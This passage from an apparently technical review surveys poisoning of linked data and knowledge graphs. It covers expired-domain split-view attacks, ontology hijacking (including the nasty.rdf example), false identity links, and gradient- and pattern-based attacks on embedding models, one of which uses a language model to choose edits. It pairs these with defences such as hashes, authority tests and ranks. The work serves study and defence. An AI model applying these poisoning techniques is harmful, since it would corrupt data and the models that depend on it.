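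This is split-view poisoning applied to definitions instead of images. It affects only programs that fetch the definitions. An IRI works as a name even when its address doesn't resolve, so two datasets that use the same dead IRI can still be linked through it, and a new owner of the address doesn't affect a program that uses its own stored copy of the vocabulary.

*Best Practices for Implementing FAIR Vocabularies and Ontologies on the Web* (2020) raises the question of what happens to a vocabulary's domain once the project's funding ends. It recommends redirect services such as purl.org, which the Internet Archive now hosts, and w3id.org. The publisher uses an IRI at the service, and the service forwards each request to the file's current location. If the file moves, the publisher updates the forwarding address and the IRI stays the same.

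Redirects help only if somebody maintains them. If the domain behind a forgotten redirect lapses, the "permanent" IRI will send programs to whoever registers it next. *Dead on Arrival?* (Scarpa, 2026), a survey of ontologies for cultural heritage, describes w3id.org addresses that broke because ontology authors had reorganised their files on GitHub without updating the redirect. It also describes ontologies whose authors never controlled the domain. Protégé, the most widely used ontology editor, fills in a default address on www.semanticweb.org, and many authors leave it there. No web server answers at those addresses, but whoever controls the domain could set one up.

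Maven Central, a public library of Java components, has a similar problem. It lets anyone who proves control of example.com publish under the name com.example, but checks only once. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) found that 15% of these names were still in place after ownership of the matching domain had ended. In 214 cases, someone published under the name after the domain was registered again. This doesn't prove an attack, because the publisher could just as easily have been the original developer as the new owner. The researchers found no such outdated names in systems that check ownership at every use. Linked data generally has no ownership check at all, which suggests that the problem could be at least as common there, but the study didn't cover it.

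### How many addresses have died or changed

Researchers have repeatedly found that linked-data addresses stop working or return different content. *Time travel for knowledge graphs* (2022) cites a 2013 study that monitored 86,696 RDF documents for 29 weeks. About 38% of the documents changed and 5% disappeared permanently. For vocabularies, *The Landscape of Ontology Reuse Approaches* (2020) cites a survey in which 23% of 256 ontologies from a public registry were unavailable.

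More recent figures for ontologies are better, but a small number of unreliable ontologies can still affect billions of statements. *Why we need Ontology Archiving* (Streitmatter, 2022) reports on about 1,440 ontologies that the archive DBpedia Archivo tried to fetch three times a day from April to November 2021. About half had no problems, and only about 7% failed often or always. But in LOD-a-lot, a 2017 collection of 28.36 billion statements, about 32% of the statements used at least one term that was often unavailable or worse.

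Frey, Hofer and Hellmann (2023), in *Studying Linked Data Accessibility Healthiness for the Long Tail of the Data Web*, tested the addresses of things rather than of definitions. They requested 33.1 million addresses, and 67.7% of the requests failed without a usable response from the server. More than half of these addresses were ordinary links from Wikipedia, which may never have led to RDF. Among the 13.3 million from LOD-a-lot, about 12% returned a page normally, and about 2.4% returned data about the thing requested under a matching IRI. But the crawler allowed only ten seconds per request and stopped querying domains that were slow or failed too often, which accounts for about half of the LOD-a-lot failures. Some of the addresses had also never worked, because LOD-a-lot was compiled from downloadable files.

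These studies measure neglect rather than the risk of attack. An address can stop working because someone moved a file, even though the owner still pays for the domain. None of the studies counts the vocabulary domains that a stranger could buy, the figure needed for a comparison with the table of image datasets above.

A working address also doesn't prove that the definition is there. The European Union runs a server for the official subject codes that public datasets use. *Measuring the Installed Base* (2026) found that this server returns the standard web success code for any address in the right form, even if the subject code doesn't exist. It sent 16,063 bytes for a real code, the one for health, and a valid but empty RDF document of 170 bytes for an invented one. Across the European data portal, 1,238 datasets used codes that the EU had never defined. In 806 of them the code was the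 word "undefined", evidently because of a software bug. A checker that tests only for the success code would have accepted all of these undefined codes. It would also accept a lapsed vocabulary domain as soon as the new owner put up a server.

Definitions also change even when their domains keep the same owner. *The Massive Problem of Remote Changes in Ontology Reuse* (2025) finds that biomedical ontologies reuse enormous numbers of one another's terms, and argues that people have badly underestimated the effect of changes in a source ontology on the ontologies that reuse its terms. Most such changes are presumably improvements, but they can still alter what a program concludes from data that the publisher hasn't changed.

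### Snapshots of Wikidata and DBpedia

Wikidata publishes full dumps every week, and DBpedia's programs work from dumps of Wikipedia. If a Wikidata dump had run while "Despacito" was listed as Bulgaria's anthem, everyone who loaded that dump would have had the wrong anthem until they loaded a newer one. A false value in a Wikipedia fact box can pass into Wikipedia's dump and then into DBpedia's next release.

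The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply directly to Wikidata, because it depends on how quickly volunteers revert edits to English Wikipedia and how predictable its dumps are. Wikidata's entries have few human readers, so a plausible false value may well last longer there. An attacker then wouldn't need to time the edit carefully, because an edit that lasts a week will probably be included in a dump.

The damage is brief for a consumer that replaces its copy every week. It lasts much longer if someone has trained a model on the dump or built another dataset from it, because correcting Wikidata doesn't correct the model or the derived dataset.

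### Publishing a hash for every file

A dataset's maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a hash of each file next to its address. The user's download program computes the hash of each file it downloads and discards the file if that hash doesn't match the listed one, so an attacker who buys the domain can't get altered files into the user's copy.

The hash has to cover the part that can change. Three of the LAION datasets came with hashes of the address and caption but not of the image, which is the only part an attacker can replace. Similarly, if the Sofia archive's file relies on definitions stored elsewhere, a hash of the file won't detect changes to them. Users also have to check the hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig had published hashes of their images for years, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset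 that could verify them.

Most hash mismatches are false alarms. Site owners often compress or resize their pictures or replace them with sharper versions. CC3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, and the other 1.8 million had changed. A user who kept only images with matching hashes would have been left with a third of the original dataset.

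LAION-400M also changed quickly. About 175 million of its images, more than 40%, looked different in April 2022 from when the dataset was released the previous November. The researchers didn't have the original files, so they couldn't compare hashes and instead compared numerical descriptions of the images produced by an AI model. They counted an image as changed if the similarity fell below 0.99. An exact hash would have flagged all of these images, as well as others with changes too small for this test to detect. The researchers found no sign of an attack among the changes they looked into.

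A *perceptual hash* stays the same, or nearly the same, when a picture is only resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes these hashes. They cause fewer false alarms, but researchers have shown that an attacker can design a different picture whose hash matches. For RDF, canonicalization prevents the false alarms that a new file format would cause, but correcting a spelling mistake in a vocabulary's documentation would still change the hash.

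Hashes don't protect against data that was already false when the maintainer computed them. If an attacker had bought one of COYO-700M's expired domains during the year its makers were collecting images, a hash computed after that would match the attacker's image, and the download program would reject the original if it were restored. Similarly, a hash of a Wikipedia dump can show that the download is complete and unaltered, but not whether the dump contains vandalism.

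A consumer can also fetch from an archive instead of the live address. DBpedia Archivo keeps dated copies of ontologies, and a program can request the copy from a particular day. Frey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the archive improved access to the definitions behind 80% of the statements in LOD-a-lot. To protect against a new domain owner, the program has to name the date, because the newest copy may be the new owner's version. It will then miss any genuine corrections made after that date.

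### Random order and delay

Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, so Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy articles into its dumps in random order over 24 hours. An attacker then wouldn't know when to edit. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the chance that a malicious edit is copied before they catch it is about 2.5 / 24, or 10%.

This is higher than the 6.5% estimated without any defence, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate. The researchers thought that an attacker could typically time an edit to within an hour of the copying, and about 32% of reverts take longer than an hour. By that measure, random order would cut the attacker's chances by about two thirds. It would be less effective against someone with many accounts who keeps restoring the edit.

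Wikimedia could also copy each article, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted editors have made since before releasing the dump. About 50% of the reverts in the study came within five minutes, and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore reduce the vandalism left in the dump from 50% to 10%, counting only vandalism that somebody eventually notices. Only trusted editors' corrections should be applied because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete true statements. Neither method works well for articles that few people watch, or for false statements that look right to the volunteers who check them.

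Wikidata users can do this themselves instead of waiting for Wikimedia. They can download a dump, leave it for a week and then look up which of its values trusted editors have since reverted. The lookup takes some extra work because Wikidata stores its edit history outside RDF, where SPARQL queries can't search it (*Time travel for knowledge graphs*).

### What maintainers have changed, and whether anyone has attacked

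The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets now have SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION collections. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to turn it on. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

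When the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024, its reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those checks.

Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. It does not seem to have announced any change to the order or timing of its dumps since, though it may have made one quietly.

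Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had both a new owner and changed images. In CC3M they found one, where a domain reseller returned an advertisement in place of every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention an attacker who exploited trust in a popular plugin for WordPress, the website software, by buying the company behind it and releasing versions with a hidden back door. There is no known case of someone buying a vocabulary's domain to change its definitions, but it isn't clear who would notice. Scarpa is testing a monitor for heritage ontologies that records whether each address works, whether it returns RDF and when the content last changed, but not who owns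 the domain.

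## How does a false statement mislead a program that draws logical inferences?

A reasoner draws conclusions from the data it loads and adds them to the database. When it loads a false statement, it combines that statement with true ones and derives more false statements. How many it derives depends on what the original statement is about. A false statement about Bulgaria's national anthem leads to a few wrong conclusions about one country and one song, but a false definition of "person", or a false link between two heavily used names, can lead to millions.

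### The subclass rule

Many reasoners for web data work by *forward chaining*. They look for statements that match the conditions of a rule, add the rule's conclusion to the data, and repeat until no rule adds anything new. One of the most productive rules concerns subclasses:

if C is a subclass of D, and x is a C, then x is a D

FOAF ("Friend of a Friend"), a widely used vocabulary for describing people, defines its class `foaf:Person` as a subclass of `foaf:Agent`. If a web page states that Ivan is a person, the reasoner adds that Ivan is an agent.

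Now suppose that a stranger publishes this statement on an unrelated site, and a crawler collects it:

```
foaf:Person   rdfs:subClassOf   ex:Debtor .
```

The reasoner concludes that Ivan is a debtor, along with everyone else whom any page describes as a `foaf:Person`. *Robust and Scalable Linked Data Reasoning Incorporating Provenance and Trust Annotations* (Bonatti, Hogan and colleagues, 2011) describes a crawl of about 4 million web documents in which 163.7 million statements, some repeated, assigned something to this class. The stranger's one statement would have added a false conclusion for each person in those statements. If the stranger also stated that every debtor is a bad credit risk, the reasoner would add a second false conclusion for each person.

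### Ontology hijacking

Hogan, Harth and Polleres (2008) named this problem *ontology hijacking* in *Scalable Authoritative OWL Reasoning on a Billion Triples*. A document hijacks a class or property if it redefines someone else's term in a way that changes what a reasoner derives from other people's data. If the stranger had stated the reverse, that every debtor is a person, this would have been an ordinary extension of the vocabulary, because the reasoner would draw new conclusions only about things that somebody had already called an `ex:Debtor`.

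The researchers discovered hijacking when their reasoner produced far more conclusions than they expected. One web document put `owl:Thing`, the class that contains everything, into 55 other classes, so every known thing would have become a member of those 55 obscure classes. This document and the others they describe don't look like attacks.

A malicious definition could do worse. Polleres, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *RDFS & OWL Reasoning for Linked Data*, give an example that Polleres's own website hosted in a file called nasty.rdf:

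```
rdf:type   rdfs:subPropertyOf   owl:sameAs .
```

The property `rdf:type` connects a thing to its class, as in "Ivan is a person". The statement above implies that each thing is identical to its class, so the reasoner infers that Ivan is identical to the class of persons. It infers the same about every other person, and therefore that all people are identical to one another.

A false definition usually does more damage than a false fact about an individual because a reasoner uses definitions constantly, even though they made up only about 0.7% of the statements in the 2008 crawl.

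### Testing a source's authority over a term

Hogan and colleagues' solution is to accept a definition only from a document with authority over the term. A document is authoritative for a term if a program that looks up the term's IRI, following any redirects, arrives at that document. (Every document is also authoritative for its own blank nodes, which nobody else can refer to.)

For each rule, the reasoner checks that the document containing the definition is authoritative for the term that occurs in both the definition and the data. In the subclass rule, this term is C, which appears in "C is a subclass of D" and in "x is a C".

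| Definition | Where it is | C | Does C's IRI lead there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person is an agent | FOAF's specification | `foaf:Person` | Yes | The reasoner uses it |
| Every person is a debtor | The stranger's site | `foaf:Person` | No | The reasoner ignores it |
| Every debtor is a person | The stranger's site | `ex:Debtor` | Yes | The reasoner uses it |

The test also stops nasty.rdf, because the IRI of `rdf:type` leads to W3C's site and not to Polleres's.

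The test establishes who controls a term, not whether the definition is right. FOAF's maintainers could still publish a definition that makes a program infer that everybody is a debtor, and someone who bought another vocabulary's lapsed domain could do the same with its terms. The stranger can also still write "Ivan is an `ex:Debtor`", since that is a statement about an individual and not a definition, but would need a separate statement for each victim.

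### How many conclusions the test removes

The 2008 dataset contained 1.1 billion statements from 6.5 million sources. With the test in place, the reasoner spent about six and a half hours preparing the definitions, then derived another 1.925 billion statements in just under ten hours. In an earlier experiment with `foaf:Person`, the test had reduced the number of derived statements by a factor of 64.8. *Scalable authoritative owl reasoning for the web* (Hogan, Harth and Polleres, 2009) reports further runs on about a hundred million statements and on about a billion.

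Bonatti and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own crawl, for its most common classes and properties. They report that leaving out the test multiplied the conclusions by about 55 on average, or by about 13 excluding classes that contain everything. Weighting each term by how often it occurs lowers these factors to about 40 and 7. By the weighted count, the reasoner would have derived 156 billion statements without the test and 3.9 billion with it.

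These figures count conclusions, and nobody checked how many of the missing ones were false. The results for `foaf:Person` give some idea. Leaving aside the classes that contain everything, each statement that someone is a person led to 5 conclusions with the test and 31 without it. Of the 26 extra classes, 14 had no name, and the original data assigned nothing to 10 of the 12 named ones. One was called "Controlled vocabularies", which is not a kind of person. But the reasoner also lost `frbr:Person`, the class of persons in a vocabulary for library catalogues, and that conclusion looks correct. Bonatti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost conclusions may have been useful, and that they could not separate these from noise or spam.

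DBpedia is a clearer example of losing a legitimate conclusion. Its ontology defines its class of persons as equivalent to FOAF's. Because DBpedia is authoritative only for its own class, the reasoner may infer that DBpedia's people are FOAF persons, but not that FOAF's people are DBpedia persons. A search for members of DBpedia's class will therefore miss everyone described only in FOAF.

### Are outside definitions always unwelcome?

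Vocabularies overlap a great deal, and the people who publish mappings between them often control neither vocabulary. In *What is ontology hijacking?*, an undated exchange on a question-and-answer site, one contributor objected that almost any interesting mapping would count as hijacking under the 2008 definition. The contributor also thought the paper had confused the problem of where a definition comes from with the problem of how many conclusions a particular reasoner can handle. Davis took the threat more seriously and considered adding hijacking to the list of spam methods.

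Hogan agreed with some of the criticism and would perhaps no longer choose "such a pejorative term". Hogan wrote that some outside definitions lead to good conclusions, while others are well meant but wrong, or suit only one application. Some are malicious, or could be, and the reasoner cannot distinguish between these kinds.

The paper's definition of hijacking covers even FOAF, because FOAF's specification declares its class of agents equivalent to one in Dublin Core, another popular vocabulary. The definition also depends on the reasoner's rules. A reasoner that applies only the simpler rules of RDF Schema ignores statements of equivalence, so FOAF's declaration doesn't count as hijacking for that reasoner.

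Hogan advises people with a good mapping to persuade the vocabulary's maintainers to adopt it. This won't work if the maintainers have moved on to other things. A consumer could instead exempt a short list of trusted outside mappings from the test, although Hogan's team kept no such list. The test does discard useful work, but it is still a sensible default for a crawl of millions of documents that nobody has read.

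Polleres and colleagues describe a less strict alternative, which the search engine Sindice used on more than 700 million documents. Sindice's reasoner processed each document separately, together with the ontologies that the document referred to, directly or indirectly. The stranger's definition of a person would then affect only documents that referred to the stranger's ontology. DBpedia's mapping would work in both directions for any document that referred to DBpedia's ontology. But the reasoner would miss conclusions that depend on data from several documents.

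This approach can still fail when a dataset borrows a term from the stranger's ontology. Suppose the archive in Sofia describes the anthem's composer, Tsvetan Radoslavov, as a `foaf:Person` and borrows an unrelated term, perhaps for copyright status, from that ontology. The reasoner loads the whole ontology and concludes that Radoslavov was a debtor. In *Linked data schemata*, Feeney, Mendel Gleason and Brennan compare such ontologies to a software library that changes how other libraries behave, which programmers have considered bad practice since the 1970s. They add that misuse of equivalence statements often causes hijacking, so many of the people responsible probably don't know they have done it.

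### What one false identity link does

The authority test doesn't normally cover identity links, because `owl:sameAs` statements between individuals are data, not definitions. A reasoner that supports these links would accept the one in Davis's spam example, which equates a cheese advertisement with the Beatles.

Identity works in both directions and along chains, so if A is B and B is C, then C is A. A cluster of *n* names for the same thing therefore contains *n*² ordered pairs, counting each name's identity with itself. Take two clusters, one with 1,000 names and one with 2,000. They contain 1 million and 4 million pairs. A single false link between any two of their members merges them into one cluster of 3,000 names, which contains 9 million pairs. The link has added 4 million false ones:

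3,000² − (1,000² + 2,000²) = 2 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 4,000,000

The reasoner also copies every fact about one name to all the others. If each name started with ten facts, each of the 1,000 names gains 20,000 facts about the wrong thing and each of the 2,000 names gains 10,000, for a total of 40 million misplaced facts.

Correct clusters can be much larger than this. Polleres and colleagues mention one with 33,052 names, which contains more than a billion pairs. Most large systems avoid writing out the pairs by choosing one name to represent the cluster and storing all the facts under it. This saves a lot of space, but a false link still causes facts about two different things to be stored together.

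### Half a billion identity links

*The sameAs Problem* (Raad, Pernelle and colleagues, 2019) surveys research on wrong identity links. The largest collection it describes, sameAs.cc, contains 558.9 million links from a 2015 crawl. The links connect 179.7 million names in about 49 million clusters, with fewer than four names each on average. However, one faulty cluster contained more than 177,000 names for various countries, cities and people. A reasoner that took the links literally would derive more than 31 billion ordered pairs of supposedly identical names from this cluster and conclude that all these places and people were the same thing.

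Raad and colleagues attribute this to errors and careless use of `owl:sameAs`, not to attacks. Most identity links come from programs that guess which entries match. In evaluations in 2017 and 2018, between 67% and 86% of the matches such programs proposed were correct.

Bonatti and colleagues found that blank form fields also cause errors. FOAF treats an email address as belonging to only one person, so a reasoner merges entries that share one. Some websites exported the value `mailto:`, with nothing after it, for every user who had not given an address. If 10,000 people left the field blank, the reasoner would merge all their entries and derive 100 million pairs of matching entries. A spammer could deliberately cause the same effect with a shared homepage, one of the methods that Hasnain and colleagues listed.

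Estimates of how many identity links are wrong range from 2.8% to 20%. The error rate is hard to estimate partly because experts disagree about what counts as the same thing. When three experts judged the same 250 links, they accepted 73, 132 and 181. Few people would defend a link between Barack Obama and the Obama administration. But a chemist may treat two medicines with the same chemical structure and different manufacturers as the same, while a pharmacist who has to order them may treat them as different.

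### Finding the wrong links

Researchers have tried several kinds of evidence to identify wrong links. In the results Raad and colleagues collected, *precision* is the share of flagged links that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong links that a method flags.

| Reason to suspect a link | Links examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leads to a logical contradiction | 3.77 million | 85% | 40% |
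| The texts that describe the two things don't match | 411 | 93% | 75% |
| It fits poorly with the other statements around the two names | 100 | 49% | 68% |
| Few other links connect the two groups of names | 558.9 million | 40–73% | 93% |

Contradictions are strong evidence but rare. The method that relied on them found only 280 contradictory clusters among 2.8 million. One reason is that the data contains few statements that two things are different. The 2015 crawl contained about 3,600 such statements, or one for every 155,000 identity links.

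Comparing descriptions gave the best results, but on a very small sample, and many names on the web have no description to compare. Another approach assumes that a single dataset won't use two names for one thing, so a link that implies otherwise must be wrong. One study concluded that most of these apparent duplicates do come from wrong links, but a second examined 100 and found that 90% were real duplicates.

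The method with the highest recall uses only the pattern of identity links. Suppose 40 names for Bulgaria have many links to one another, and a single link connects them to a group of names for "Despacito". The method divides the network into densely linked groups and gives this single link a high error score, especially if no link runs in the opposite direction.

A consumer who removes every link the method flags will also lose some correct ones. Suppose that 30 links in 1,000 are wrong. With 93% recall, the method flags about 28 of them. It also flags about 42 correct links if its precision is 40%, or about 10 if its precision is 73%. This may be an acceptable loss, since removing a correct link leaves two entries for the same thing, whereas keeping a false one can merge thousands of names. But a careful attacker might avoid detection by publishing many false links in both directions, and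 the survey reports no test against such an attacker.

*Ontology Reuse* (2022) applied a similar idea to an ontology of computer science topics, in which some links to DBpedia wrongly led to musicians and rivers. The method collected the linked DBpedia entries, built a graph of the connections among them and looked for entries that were poorly connected to the rest. It found 140 suspicious links for a reviewer to check by hand. The method worked because the ontology covers one subject, whereas a general knowledge graph can correctly include both rivers and musicians.

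Authority can also help a program judge identity links. Polleres and colleagues describe a proposal to trust a link more if its publisher controls one of the two names it connects, and more still if the publisher controls both. The cheese spammer controls only the name of the cheese, so the spammer's link would get less trust than one whose publisher controls both names.

### Conclusions that carry a record of their support

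A reasoner can treat some of its conclusions as more reliable than others. Bonatti and colleagues attach three values to each statement: whether the operator has blacklisted it, whether it depends on a definition that fails the authority test, and a rank. They calculate the rank with a version of PageRank, the method Google first used to order search results. A document ranks highly if other high-ranking documents link to it, and a statement's rank is the sum of the ranks of the documents that contain it. To make this possible, the crawler stores each statement with the address of its source, much as a named graph would.

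The reasoner gives each conclusion the weakest of each value among the statements used to derive it. For example, "Ivan is a person" might have a rank of 0.00002 because it comes from Ivan's homepage, and "every person is an agent" might have a rank of 0.014 because it comes from FOAF. The conclusion "Ivan is an agent" then gets a rank of 0.00002. "Ivan is a debtor" might have a similar rank, but it is also marked as depending on an unauthorised definition, so a consumer can filter it out. If the reasoner finds several ways to derive a conclusion, it keeps the record of the strongest derivation.

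In their experiment, Bonatti and colleagues discarded unauthorised definitions at the start, so only the ranks still varied. On nine ordinary computers, calculating the ranks took about 36 hours and the reasoning took 14.6 hours. More than 99% of the conclusions took their rank from a statement about an individual rather than a definition, so a conclusion about Ivan was usually only as well supported as the page that described him.

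*An Introduction to Fuzzy & Annotated Semantic Web Languages* (2018) covers a related system in which each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and a chosen function combines the degrees. The choice of function greatly affects long chains of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on ten statements that each have a degree of 0.9, multiplying the degrees gives the conclusion a degree of about 0.35, while taking the minimum, as Bonatti and colleagues do with ranks, gives 0.9.

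Bonatti and colleagues point out that a spammer can raise a statement's rank in their system by repeating it in many unimportant documents, because the rank is a sum over the documents that contain the statement. With the usual PageRank settings, even a document that nobody links to has a rank of at least 0.15 divided by the number of documents. In a crawl of 4 million documents, about 370 such documents would be enough to raise a false statement to the average rank.

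### Contradictions

False statements sometimes contradict true ones. In classical logic a single contradiction is a disaster, because anything at all follows from it. Polleres and colleagues use the example of Hasso Plattner, a founder of the software company SAP. DBpedia lists Plattner as a person, and FOAF states that nothing is both a person and an organisation. Plattner is therefore not an organisation. If someone publishes the statement that Plattner is one, it becomes possible to prove that Sofia is in Norway:

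1. Plattner is an organisation.
2. Therefore, Plattner is an organisation or Sofia is in Norway. (An "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
3. Plattner is not an organisation.
4. Therefore, Sofia is in Norway.

Any other claim could be derived in the same way as the one about Sofia. A program that followed classical logic completely could therefore derive every possible statement from a crawl containing one contradiction, and a large crawl always contains some.

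Rule-based reasoners avoid this because they have no rule for step 2. Each of their rules produces one kind of conclusion from statements that match a fixed pattern, and none can introduce an arbitrary claim about Sofia. The rule for incompatible classes only reports that something belongs to two classes that exclude each other, without adding a new fact. However, the reasoner keeps both statements about Plattner and continues to draw conclusions from each.

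Bonatti and colleagues found about 301,000 contradictions in their crawl and the conclusions drawn from it. Nearly 98% were badly formed values, such as the word "True" where a property required a whole number. Only 7,114 involved incompatible classes. The rest of the data may still contain false statements, since most false statements contradict nothing. For example, "Every person is a debtor" would cause a contradiction only if somebody had stated that a certain person, or some class of people, was not in debt.

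The ranks can help decide which statement to remove when two lead to a contradiction. In one case, 5,549 documents stated that OpenLink Software was an organisation. A single document stated that the company "knows" somebody, and because FOAF reserves this property for people, the reasoner inferred that the company was a person. The first statement had a rank of 0.000391 and the second 0.000020, so the repair method would remove the second.

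The researchers also considered removing as few statements as possible, whatever their rank. They preferred to use the ranks because a spammer could publish many statements that all conflicted with one true statement, and removing the true one would then be the smallest repair. But a high rank doesn't guarantee accuracy. The highest-ranked contradiction in the crawl was in a document from Freebase, a large knowledge graph, and that document ranked 23rd out of almost 4 million.

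## How do false statements mislead models trained on knowledge graphs?

If a reasoner concludes from a false statement that Ivan is a debtor, someone can find that statement and delete it along with the conclusions drawn from it. But deleting the statement from the graph isn't enough to correct a knowledge-graph embedding. This kind of model represents every entity and relation (a property, in RDF terms) as a vector, or list of numbers, and uses the vectors to score how plausible a statement is. A false statement in the training data shifts some of these numbers, and they stay shifted until someone retrains the model without it.

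The main use of these models is *link prediction*, guessing statements that are missing from a graph. Suppose a graph doesn't give Tsvetan Radoslavov's country of citizenship. The model scores "Radoslavov, citizen of, Bulgaria", "Radoslavov, citizen of, Norway" and so on for every entity in the graph, then ranks the answers. A drug company can use the same method to look for drugs that might treat a disease. An attacker can change the answer without adding a false citizenship to the graph, because other statements about Radoslavov also affect the ranking.

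### Two scoring functions and a worked example

Write h, r and t for the vectors of a statement's subject, relation and value. TransE, one of the oldest embedding models, treats a relation as a step from one point to another:

score = −‖h + r − t‖

The score is highest, at zero, when adding the relation to the subject leads exactly to the value. DistMult multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products:

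score = Σ hᵢ × rᵢ × tᵢ

A graph contains only statements that somebody has entered as true, so the training program makes false ones by replacing the subject or value with another entity. It then adjusts the vectors until the statements in the graph score higher than the invented ones. If the graph contains a false statement, the program trains on it as if it were true.

Here is a two-dimensional TransE model. The graph's only statement about Radoslavov is that he was born in Svishtov, a Bulgarian town.

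| Relation or entity | Vector |
|---|---|
| born in | (1, 0) |
| died in | (0, 1) |
| citizen of | (2, 0) |
| Svishtov | (1, 1) |
| Oslo | (0, 8) |
| Bulgaria | (2, 1) |
| Norway | (2, 5) |

For "born in Svishtov" to fit perfectly, Radoslavov must be at (0, 1), because (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). Adding "citizen of" gives (2, 1), Bulgaria's exact position. Norway is 4 units away, so Bulgaria ranks first.

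Now someone adds the false statement that Radoslavov died in Oslo, which would fit exactly if he were at (0, 7). No point fits both statements exactly. If training minimises the squared distances and keeps the other vectors fixed, he moves to the average, (0, 4). Adding "citizen of" now gives (2, 4), which is 3 units from Bulgaria and 1 from Norway. The model ranks Norway first, although nobody stated that he was Norwegian.

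If the graph had contained nine true statements that all placed Radoslavov at (0, 1), the false statement would have moved him only to (0, 1.6), and Bulgaria would still have ranked first. Real training moves all the vectors at once, in many more dimensions, but the number of true statements about an entity still matters.

### Choosing the most harmful statement

Researchers usually measure the damage by training a model, changing the graph, training again and comparing the ranks of the correct answers. The standard measure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank. If three correct answers rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53.

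*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of attacks that add or delete facts in a knowledge graph to mislead models trained on it. The attack used the gradient of the scoring function to find the direction in which moving an entity's vector would lower a chosen prediction's score fastest. It then estimated how far each possible addition or deletion would push the vector in that direction, and made the changes with the largest estimated effect. On WN18, a graph of word meanings from WordNet, one deletion per prediction cut the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the TransE model from 0.39 to 0.11, and six additions cut it to 0.21. On FB15k, taken from Freebase, eight additions cut it only from 0.26 to 0.24, no more than random additions did.

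They also tried changing statements about an entity's neighbours, since someone who checks the facts about Radoslavov may not check those about Svishtov. This had less effect. Twenty such additions on WN18 lowered TransE's MRR to 0.32.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, looked for the training statement that most influenced a prediction. One of their methods compares the lists of products that DistMult would normally add up, and picks the nearby training statement whose list is most similar to the prediction's. It worked about as well as estimating what would happen if training left a statement out, which took much more computation. They tested 100 predictions that the original model had ranked first, so the MRR started at 1.00. On WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, deleting the most influential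 statement for each prediction lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.25, while deleting a random nearby statement lowered it to 0.87. The most effective additions lowered it only to 0.89.

The attacks on FB15k-237, a revised version of FB15k, did less harm than they appear to have done. The best deletions lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.56, but deleting the same number of statements at random from anywhere in the graph lowered it to 0.68. A hundred random deletions among 272,115 statements can have little effect, so most of the drop to 0.68 probably comes from retraining. Close rankings change slightly each time the model is retrained, and the test predictions were chosen because they ranked first, so they could fall but not rise. The best additions lowered MRR to 0.61, compared with 0.66 for random ones.

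*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), by the same team, exploits patterns that the models learn. Its attacks lower the rank of a correct answer by raising the score of a wrong one. One pattern is symmetry. DistMult gives a statement the same score in both directions, because h × r × t equals t × r × h. An attacker who wants the model to prefer Norway can therefore add "Norway, citizen of, Radoslavov", and the model will also raise its score for "Radoslavov, citizen of, Norway". Another pattern, composition, uses a chain of two statements, for example that Radoslavov worked for a certain company and that the company is in Norway.

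| MRR on WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random additions nearby | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Symmetry | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Composition (best result for the attacker) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Symmetry worked best on all four models, but it can produce statements that no person would believe. A simple rule that only people can be citizens would reject the one about Norway. Composition can produce more believable statements, but it did little harm to three of the models and improved TransE's predictions. The team thinks TransE responds so strongly to this pattern that the added statements helped the correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

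### Attacks without access to the model

All three studies assume that the attacker has the model's vectors, but later methods need less access. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) learns logical rules from the training graph alone, finds the statements that best explain a prediction, and removes or alters one. This method did about as well as methods with full access to the model.

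In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked a language model multiple-choice questions about which statements to delete or add. On WN18RR, its deletions lowered DistMult's MRR from 1 to 0.21, but its additions lowered it only to 0.92. On FB15k-237, its deletions were no more effective than random ones against DistMult (MRR fell to 0.65 and 0.66 respectively), but they were more effective against TransE. One example, in which the graph already contained the answer in reverse, may help explain why WN18RR is so easy to attack. To weaken the prediction that "feverish" is related to "pyrexia", the language model deleted the statement that "pyrexia" is related to "feverish".

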